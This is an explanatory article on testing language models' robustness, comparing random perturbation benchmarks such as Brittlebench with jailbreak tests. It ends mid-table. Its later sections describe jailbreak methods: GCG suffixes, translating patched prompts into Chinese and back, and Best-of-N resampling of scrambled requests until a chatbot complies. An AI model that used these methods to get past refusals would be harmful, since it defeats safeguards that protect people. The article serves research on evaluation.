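The tester starts with a task that has known answers, such as a multiple-choice exam, so that a program can score thousands of replies. The tester then perturbs the questions, so "Which gas do plants absorb?" might become "Whcih gas do plants absrob?" or "WHICH GAS DO PLANTS ABSORB?". These changes are model-agnostic, meaning the tester picks them without looking at the model under test. If a random number generator chooses which letters to swap, the tester records its starting number, or seed, so that others can produce exactly the same text.

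Research teams often write their own perturbation software, and one team's "typos" may be much harsher than another's. Tran (2026) argues in *perturber* that such differences make robustness figures from different studies hard to compare. Tran's software, from IBM, offers 68 standard perturbations, and the rule-based ones always give the same output for the same seed.

The tester also has to check that each change is semantics-preserving, meaning that the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same. Swapping a few letters rarely alters either, but changing whole words can. In an early test of this kind, Moradi and Samwald therefore generated character-level changes automatically but had three people check edits such as deleted words and synonyms (*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, 2021).

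Finally, the tester runs every model on the same variants and reports the change in accuracy. This is a net change, so a chatbot that gets 30 fewer questions right may have lost 30 correct answers, or lost 130 and gained 100. Tran found that swapping in easily confused words barely changed the accuracy of any model tested on a set of science questions, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

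Such small changes matter partly because models process text as tokens. A typo or capital letters can break a familiar word into several rare tokens. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tested a model that builds up words from smaller units instead of using a fixed vocabulary of tokens. It lost less accuracy than an ordinary model when the researchers scrambled or deleted 10% of the characters in each word. When they put the prompt in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

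### From blurred photographs to reformatted prompts

Image researchers were using fixed perturbations by 2019, when the benchmark ImageNet-C applied blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs at set strengths. CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, similarly included tests of whether the output stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) included these tests in a broad comparison of language models. It made mild changes to each question, such as common misspellings and altered capitals, and scored the model by its worst result across all versions of the question. For two datasets, it also included edits that do change the correct answer, to check that the model's answer changes accordingly. HELM left out adversarial attacks because searching for the worst possible input would have taken too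 many queries to each model.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, looked only at formatting. A prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", or put the same labels in capitals and follow them with a dash. The researchers wrote a grammar that defines which formats are equivalent. It can vary the capitals in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between parts and the numbering of options, but never the words. They measured the spread between the best and worst format:

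$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with format $p_i$. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, on Llama-2 13B, was 76 points.

Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2 13B or Llama-2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

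Their tool, FormatSpread, does use the tested model's scores. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, testing the most promising candidates on more questions. But it draws the candidates before testing begins and doesn't write new ones in response to the model's mistakes.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, went further. They wanted to imitate users' typos and word choices, but borrowed four attack programs that consult the model: TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which alter spelling, and TextFooler and BertAttack, which replace words. Each program looks for the change δ, within the allowed set C, that raises the model's loss the most across a whole dataset:

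$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P+\delta, x]), y\big].$$

P is the instruction and x the question that follows it. The search program chose typos that hurt the model's performance, though they may look like a user's slips. The other three methods in the benchmark used text that doesn't depend on the model, such as random strings, the phrase "and true is true", and instructions translated from other languages.

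The word-replacement attacks reduced performance by an average of 33% according to the paper's results section, or 39% according to its introduction. These are relative figures, so a fall from 60% to 40% accuracy counts as 33%. GPT-4 lost only 8%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT, but the comparison isn't fair because GPT-4 was tested with prompts made to break ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues did this because running the attacks on GPT-4 itself would have cost too much. They found that such prompts transferred poorly between models, which they acknowledge may explain GPT-4's result.

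### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, chose all their changes in advance. Meta published this benchmark in March 2026 and revised it in October. It has 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word changes: typos, missing common words such as "the", words split in two or run together, and extra spaces between words or around punctuation.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
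- Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases: GPT-4o rewrites the question by changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure or anything it likes.

Some of these perturbations are stronger than they sound. By default, the typo program has a 50% chance of altering each word, far more often than most users would mistype one.

The researchers applied the perturbations to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC (school science), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes code, and GSM8K, where it solves school maths problems.

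To check that the four riskiest word changes preserved meaning, the researchers had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered multiple-choice questions with the originals. GPT-5 rated all but five (99.8%) as keeping all the crucial information. Some failures came from splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting a word such as "of" from a statement about quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

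That is good evidence that the correct answers hadn't changed, but the judges saw the original beside each altered question, which makes a garbled word much easier to recognise. Tran used a stricter criterion, whether a Llama model judged two texts to have the same meaning, and the rate for word-level changes was lower, at 74%. The two studies used different perturbations, so only part of this gap comes from the criterion.

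### How far accuracy fell

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models and six open ones. The table gives their results on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. For each group of perturbations, it shows the drop in percentage points caused by the most harmful one. The last column is a plain average over all 15 perturbations, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

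| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases | Average of the four groups | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
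| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.72 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

The paper's averages, such as 2.58 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, are therefore averages of the worst case in each group. For example, Llama 3.1 8B looks more than twice as fragile as GPT-5 on this measure but only slightly more fragile on the plain average. A few perturbations hurt Llama badly, while paraphrasing raised its accuracy by two to three points, which counts as zero in the group average.

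The results also depend on the models' settings. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and scored lower on the original questions than even the smallest Qwen model, so its row is a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with more reasoning. The results don't cover the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

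Individual figures are also quite uncertain. Resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's drop from word changes and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's, so the data don't clearly show which model is more robust to messy text.

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. Tran quotes 12% for the same benchmark, apparently from the earlier version. Some individual results were worse. Putting quotation marks around the text lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. Applying two perturbations in a row lowered the same model's performance on MMLU by up to about 45%, and their order affected the result.

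The largest losses were on HumanEval, where word changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the changes into their code, for example by putting a space in the middle of a variable name, which stops a program from running. Whether such changes preserve meaning is debatable, since a broken name in code is a real error and the 2,400-question check covered only multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, added context improved Llama 3.3 70B's score by almost 12 points.

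### How often rankings change

People often use benchmarks to decide which model is better, so a perturbation that lowers all models' scores equally would matter little to that decision. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The figure doesn't include Claude or GPT-5.

A ranking counts as changed even if two nearly equal models swap places. To measure the size of the change, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which for K models is

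$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is how many places model k moves. Identical rankings give 1. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, which amounts to one or two such swaps. Line breaks and quotation marks gave 0.63 and 0.67, which are much more serious changes.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Mizrahi and colleagues that covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' scores and rankings in that study. A small lead on a benchmark with one fixed prompt is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

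### Splitting the variance

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model always fails the same questions or fails different ones depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by recording a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, then splitting the variance of these numbers:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{due to wording}}.$$

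Y is the result, D is the question, and P is the version of the prompt. Suppose there are two questions with four versions each. The model gets one question right in all four versions and the other in two of the four. Six of the eight answers are correct, so the mean of Y is 0.75 and its total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

The questions have average scores of 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the overall mean, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average to 0.125. The total variance is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875. Brittleness is the share of the total variance due to wording, 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

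By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. MMLU and GPQA had the highest shares of the benchmarks, at over half. The researchers suggest that many models now have similar ability on these two, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

Because brittleness is a share, it can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong. For example, on 100 questions with four versions each, one model might get 99 questions right every time and the last one right half the time, for a brittleness of about 50%. A second model might always get 50 right, always get 40 wrong, and get the other ten right half the time. Its brittleness is only about 10%, even though wording affects ten times as many of its answers. The score helps explain where a model's errors come from, but the number of answers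 that change is a better guide to how often users will notice the effect of wording.

Random variation between runs can also inflate the score. Chatbots often pick tokens at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly however it is worded, it will typically get about two of four versions right, and the formula will count all of that variation as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and can't separate the two effects, so they treat their figure as an upper limit. Running the unaltered prompt several times would show how much of the variation is noise.

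A harsher set of perturbations would raise every model's brittleness score. The score also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, which makes models look more stable than they are. The small effect of paraphrasing may be misleading, because GPT-4o could have rewritten the questions in plainer, more standard English that is easier to answer.

### Wrong answers or unreadable ones

The strongest disagreement is over whether models make these mistakes at all. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. It compared common scoring methods, which use the probabilities of the answer options or look for an exact match, with a judge model that decides whether a reply means the same as the correct answer.

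On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with the usual scoring and half a point with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. The increase was smaller on GPQA, from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models. On a mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

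In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that irregular spacing reduced a small Gemma model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 43% to 0%. Random guessing would get some right, so the scoring program must have been unable to match the replies to the options. When the researchers restricted which tokens the model could use and told it which answers were allowed, its accuracy returned to over 40%.

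Brittlebench is open to the same objection, because its program accepts only answers inside a particular tag. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, so the program probably couldn't find an answer in many of its replies. But missing answers can't explain every drop. When Romanou and colleagues excluded them in a separate analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 still fell from 92.0% to 89.2% under three kinds of word change, and reasoning before it answered reduced the loss only slightly.

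In Hua and colleagues' own data, answers also change with the template. People checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of questions (52% on GPQA) got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Average accuracy can still stay steady because gains and losses cancel out, as they did with Tran's confused words. The study varied only the instructions and answer format, so it has little bearing on typos in the question.

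A judge model can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two replies. One judge reached the same majority verdict with both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other on seven. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better reply is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge from two judges. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) is right that researchers who replace a rigid scoring program with a judge should measure the judge's sensitivity.

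### Do larger models cope better?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that larger models were less sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Fine-tuning and worked examples also reduced this sensitivity. Their measure tracks how parts of the prompt combine to influence the output, so it can detect instability even when the answer stays the same.

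*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* stresses that sensitivity to prompt wording doesn't disappear with size, and cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for a Llama-2 chatbot with 70 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues also reject the idea that scale solves the problem. Sensitivity can still shrink as models grow, though not always. In Brittlebench, the average loss across perturbation groups falls from 11.45 points to 5.72 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, but Qwen3 8B does worse than Qwen3 4B. Most of Llama's improvement is on padding and added context, while the loss from word changes falls only from 9.4 points to 7.1.

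## How the two kinds of test differ

Brittlebench can show how much accuracy a chatbot loses when a program misspells about half the words in a question. The program picks typos at random, so the result doesn't show whether some rare misspelling would get the same chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. A jailbreak test searches for such a change. Both tests report the percentage of failures after a change to the input, but the jailbreak test counts failures under changes chosen to cause them rather than random ones.

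### An average and a maximum

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the two quantities side by side. They were training image classifiers, but the formulas also work for text. Let x be a prompt, y the correct answer, f the model and δ a change to the prompt, so that x + δ is the prompt after the change. L is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average failure rate is

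$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big],$$

where r is a fixed distribution of changes, such as swapping two neighbouring letters in one word out of twenty. The worst-case failure rate is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where Δ contains every change the attacker may make. Both formulas average over prompts and differ only in the inner step. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely misspellings and the model gets it wrong with three of them. That question counts as 0.003 of a failure in the average and as a whole failure in the worst case.

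In a jailbreak test, x is a request the model should refuse. L is 1 when a judge decides that the reply gives forbidden help, because there is no correct answer to compare the reply with.

The word "budget" has two meanings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses it for how far an altered input may be from the original, which helps to define Δ. It can also mean the queries, time or money available to an attacker, which determine how much of Δ the search can cover. For example, GCG's 256,000 evaluations cover almost none of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

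Robey and colleagues also propose a measure between the two. It counts a prompt as a failure only if the share of changes that make the model fail exceeds a threshold, ρ. The question for which three of 1,000 misspellings make the model fail would count as a failure when ρ is 0.1% but not when ρ is 1%. This is a sensible way to keep a few rare failures from dominating a test of accidental changes. It is less suitable for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one change that works.

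### Why sampling misses the maximum

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate a model's average failure rate. If a model fails on 4% of 1,000 randomly chosen and randomly altered questions, the true rate is probably within about 1.2 percentage points of that, no matter how many alterations are possible.

The same paper shows how badly sampling can miss the maximum. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly appear never to fail. An attacker who uses gradients or the system's replies to choose the next input may find a failure much sooner.

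A search for attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature* that a successful attack proves the model can fail on that input, but after an unsuccessful one, a different attack might still work. If a tester finds successful attacks for 30 requests out of 100, the worst-case rate is at least 30%, provided the judge was right about all 30. The other 70 might be safe, or a better search might find attacks that work on them.

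The bound can be very loose. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks improbable text. They used a modified GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and averaged the results over three runs. With up to 100 steps, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of the requests. Against the same model and filter, the rate fell to 36.0% when they started every search from the same suffix instead of reusing one found for an earlier request. It fell to 9.3% when the search split text into tokens differently from the model under attack. A tester who made that tokenisation mistake would have reported that the system withstood more than 90% of attacks, while the full method with up to 500 steps succeeded on 99.3% of the requests.

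A single success rate also doesn't show how quickly a system fails. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which covers attacks that limit the size of each change to the input, recommends plotting accuracy against that size. For a chatbot, a tester could plot the share of jailbroken requests against the number of queries.

Mathematical proofs can limit how much any attack could achieve, though so far only for small changes. Chen and colleagues studied safety detectors that average their verdicts over randomly altered copies of a request. For a detector built on GPT-4o, they proved that the average AdvBench request would still be flagged after an attacker replaced any two or so of its tokens. A GCG suffix normally has 20 tokens. When they used suffixes of that length to attack three defences that alter prompts at random, 62% to 88% of the replies were still refusals. They don't trust those figures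 as a measure of safety, because randomness can make it harder to find a working suffix without removing the weakness, and 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into one that looks harmless.

### Three totals from the same answers

Even with a fixed set of perturbations, the result depends on when the tester takes the worst case. Goodfellow gives an example with two test items and two attacks, each of which breaks a different item. Here it is with questions and perturbations:

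| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B | The question's own worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two of the four answers are right, so mean accuracy is 50%. Accuracy under the worst single perturbation is also 50%, because A and B cause the same number of errors. If each question is tested with the perturbation that makes the model get it wrong, accuracy is 0%.

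With n questions and k perturbations, let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under perturbation j, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}}_{\text{mean}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij}}_{\text{worst single perturbation}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j a_{ij}}_{\text{each question's own worst}}.$$

Accuracy under the worst perturbation for each question can be almost 100 percentage points lower than mean accuracy or accuracy under the worst single perturbation. With 100 questions and 100 perturbations that each make the model fail a different question, the model scores 99% under every perturbation. Its mean accuracy and its accuracy under the worst single perturbation are therefore both 99%, but its accuracy is 0% when each question is tested with the perturbation that breaks it.

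Published studies use all three totals, often under the same word, "robustness":

- **Mean over perturbations.** *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common measure, the performance drop rate, which is the fall in the average score on altered inputs as a fraction of the original score. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) averages the size of the change across transformations, so a gain under one doesn't cancel a loss under another.
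- **Worst single perturbation.** Romanou and colleagues report this within each of Brittlebench's four groups. The spread that Sclar and colleagues measured between prompt formats also compares whole-dataset scores, one format at a time.
- **Each item's own worst.** *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* scores each question this way. So do most jailbreak studies, since the attacker can use a different prompt for every request and needs only one to work.

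A universal suffix is an exception among jailbreaks because the same string has to work on every request. Zou and colleagues' combined success rate for GPT-4 counts a request as a success if any of four strings works on it, so it is higher than the rate for any single string.

The right way to combine scores across wordings depends on who picks the wording. For someone who types a question once, typos included, the mean score is roughly right. A company that puts one fixed template around every question needs the score with that template, which could be as low as the worst template's score. For an attacker who can try several prompts and keep whichever works best, the relevant score is the lowest one for each question. Goodfellow points out that this assumes the attacker is able to experiment. A service that bans accounts after a few suspicious messages makes experimenting harder, unless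 the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on.

The worst case can matter even when there is no attacker. In their 2023 study of text and image attacks, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Engineers may want to know how it behaves in the worst possible conditions even if they don't believe anyone would try to make it crash.

### The two tests side by side

The formulas leave out several practical differences:

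| | Perturbation benchmark | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | The tester or a random number generator, in advance | A person or program trying to break the model |
| Does the choice depend on the model? | No | Usually, through its gradients, probabilities or replies |
| Must the meaning stay the same? | Yes, or the answer key is wrong | No, but the reply must still provide what the attacker wanted |
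| What counts as a failure? | A wrong answer | Forbidden help |
| Which requests are eligible? | Any with a known answer | Those the model should refuse |
| What is the budget? | A set number of versions per question | Limits on what the attacker may change, and on queries, time or money |
| How fast does the test age? | Slowly, as models improve or learn the questions | Quickly, as developers block known prompts or change the model |

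Jailbreaks differ from older attacks as well as from typos in the row on eligible requests. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observe in *SmoothLLM* that jailbreaks arise only when someone asks for objectionable content, whereas an attacker can build a classical adversarial example from any input, including a harmless picture of a panda. Prompt injections are closer to the classical case because they can hijack a harmless request, such as one to summarise a CV.

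A jailbreak score doesn't show whether a model is useful, since a chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. When Robey and colleagues tested a defence, they couldn't use AdvBench to measure its effect on ordinary use because AdvBench contains no harmless requests. They had to run the defended models on separate benchmarks of ordinary tasks. A perturbation benchmark in which no question should be refused can't show whether a model would refuse harmful requests, so a model with no safety training could get a perfect score.

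The same paper gives an example of how quickly jailbreak results can become outdated. About two months after Zou and colleagues published their transfer results, the researchers tried to reproduce some of them. Suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, not far below the original 34.3%. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 34.5% to 5.6%. They think OpenAI had probably patched the model, but they ran only one trial. Meade and colleagues also found little transfer to GPT-4.

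A perturbation benchmark stays usable for longer than a set of jailbreak prompts because developers have little reason to block a particular typo. If models have seen the altered questions in training, the tester can generate new alterations by changing the random seed, though the underlying questions are harder to replace.

### The worst of eleven phrasings

Some tests report a model's worst result over a fixed set of prompts, without searching for prompts that do worse. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) started from a small set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, and people corrected any that changed the meaning or read unnaturally. Each tested model then answered all eleven versions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better,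 so a score of 50% means the two were equally good.

Llama-2 70B scored 32.2% on the original requests and averaged 29.2% across the eleven versions. It scored 9.4% on the worst version of each request and 54.9% on the best. Which model looked better could also depend on whether the comparison used average or worst-case scores. A Gemma model with seven billion weights scored higher than Llama-2 70B on average (31.0%) but lower in the worst case (8.7%).

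Because there were only eleven phrasings, the researchers could compute the maximum failure among them exactly, though another phrasing might have been worse. They chose all eleven before seeing any model's answers, as in a perturbation benchmark, but picked the worst one for each model afterwards, as an attacker would.

The worst phrasing was hardly ever the same for all seven models. Even models in the Llama family shared a worst phrasing for only 2% of requests, and models in the Gemma family for 13%. Cao and colleagues tried and failed to predict the worst phrasing from features such as the probability the model assigned to the text. A fixed list of "hard" wordings would therefore miss many of a new model's weak points.

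Part of the gap between average and worst-case scores may be noise. If a coin toss decided each comparison, whatever the wording, a model would lose at least one of eleven comparisons 99.95% of the time, and its worst-case score would be close to zero. The worst case is informative only alongside the average and a measure of how much scores vary when the wording stays the same. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which tests ways of training models on this benchmark, reports the original, best, worst and average scores together, so readers can at least compare them.

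### Attacks saved as a fixed test

An attack designed for one model becomes a model-agnostic test when someone runs it on another. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) deliberately reuses attacks in this way. GLUE is a set of language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used automated attacks to alter GLUE questions so that three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) would get them wrong, and kept only the alterations that worked on all three. For changes to single words, they also discarded any example with more than 15% of its words altered.

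Five annotators then labelled each altered question, and at least four agreed on the original label for only about 10% of them. The rest had changed meaning or confused people too. If the researchers had skipped this step, they would have marked models wrong for giving reasonable answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

ELECTRA, which the attacks had not targeted, scored 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on the adversarial version. This is strong evidence that it shared weaknesses with the targeted models. However, altered wording does not explain the whole drop, because the benchmark also includes difficult questions written by people.

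Once saved, the examples stay the same whichever model is tested. A later model that does well on them has overcome weaknesses it might have shared with BERT and RoBERTa, but it may have others that a search aimed at it would find. Wang and colleagues describe their test as approximating the worst case. That description was fair for models similar to the ones they attacked, but it becomes less so as models change.

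Testing a model on a list of old jailbreaks works like an ordinary robustness test, except that the model fails by giving forbidden help rather than a wrong answer. The test is easy to run and useful for checking that an update hasn't made old jailbreaks work again. But developers can train a model to recognise the exact prompts. The jailbreak prompts shared online that Shen and colleagues tested mostly stopped working on a later version of GPT-3.5, but regained some of their effect when translated into Chinese and back. A developer who tested only the original wording would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

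### Accidents and attacks in the rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its fourth paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Its fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires them to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and its list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err. A perturbation benchmark can help show compliance with the fourth paragraph but gives little evidence about the fifth.

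The AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits prompt injections better than jailbreaks. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is clearly a third party, but it is debatable whether the phrase includes a user who jailbreaks a chatbot, because that user may have every right to use it. The requirement also covers only high-risk systems, and most chatbots aren't high-risk under the Act. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

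The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The date in the 2024 text may therefore no longer apply.

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST covers only deliberate attacks, which it classifies by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It would include a typo that an attacker chose because it made the model fail, but not the same typo made by accident.

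## When random perturbations become an attack

Random typos like those in a perturbation benchmark can also jailbreak a chatbot if someone applies them to a request it refuses and keeps generating new versions until one works.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Their program scrambled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and replaced some characters with others. It sent one version to the chatbot, had a judge model check whether the reply was harmful, and if it wasn't, sent a new random version, up to 10,000 times. They also checked every flagged reply by hand, because over so many tries even a rare mistake by the judge would produce false successes.

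Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once, unchanged. It complied with 41% within 100 versions of each request and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and complied with half of the requests within the first 100 versions, which cost $9. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%, with its optional safety filter switched off. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to RR, the defended Llama 3 model. Scale AI's red-teamers had broken RR at almost the same rate, though on different requests.

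These models all date from 2024 or earlier. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used similar random changes on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, and broke 89% or 93% of the same number of HarmBench requests within 1,000 tries, depending on the judge. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 tries on each of 100 requests and broke 89 on Llama 3.1 8B, 92 on a small Qwen model and 62 on Gemma 2 9B. The attack still works on small and older models, but neither study tested a leading model of 2026, so its success rate on the best current ones is unknown.

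Some of this success could come from random variation in the replies rather than from the changes to the text. To check, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times. On three leading models, sending 500 altered versions instead succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate without alterations. They also ran the full attack at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of the random variation. The success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so on most models the changes to the text accounted for most of the success. Repetition mattered more on Llama 3.1 8B, where Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 52 of 100 requests by sending each one unchanged 100 times.

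The successful prompts often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, working 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those rates are still much higher than a typical version's, since many requests took hundreds of tries to break, so the search does find prompts that are unusually likely to work. The researchers found no pattern in which changes succeeded, and the models couldn't distinguish the successful prompts from the failures. However, requests that took many tries on one model tended to take many on others.

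### The same average with three different outcomes

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a single try almost always fails, but at least one of 10,000 tries succeeds with probability 99.995%. But an average success rate of 0.1% across requests doesn't guarantee that repeated tries will eventually break every request. If half of the requests have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.001, yet the attack can never break more than 50% of the requests.

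Real requests are more varied than this. Feng and colleagues describe the variation with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and when α is below 1, many requests have a p very close to zero. To find the share of requests that survive N tries, average $(1-p)^N$ over this density, written f:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

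Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds once N is much larger than β. The last expression is a power law, so with α = 0.5, making ten times as many tries reduces the number of unbroken requests to about 32% of what it was.

The table compares the three cases. The parameters are invented, and all three have an average p of 0.001. The figures are the percentage of requests broken:

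| Tries per request | Every request has p = 0.001 | Half have p = 0.002, half have p = 0 | Beta with α = 0.5, β = 499.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
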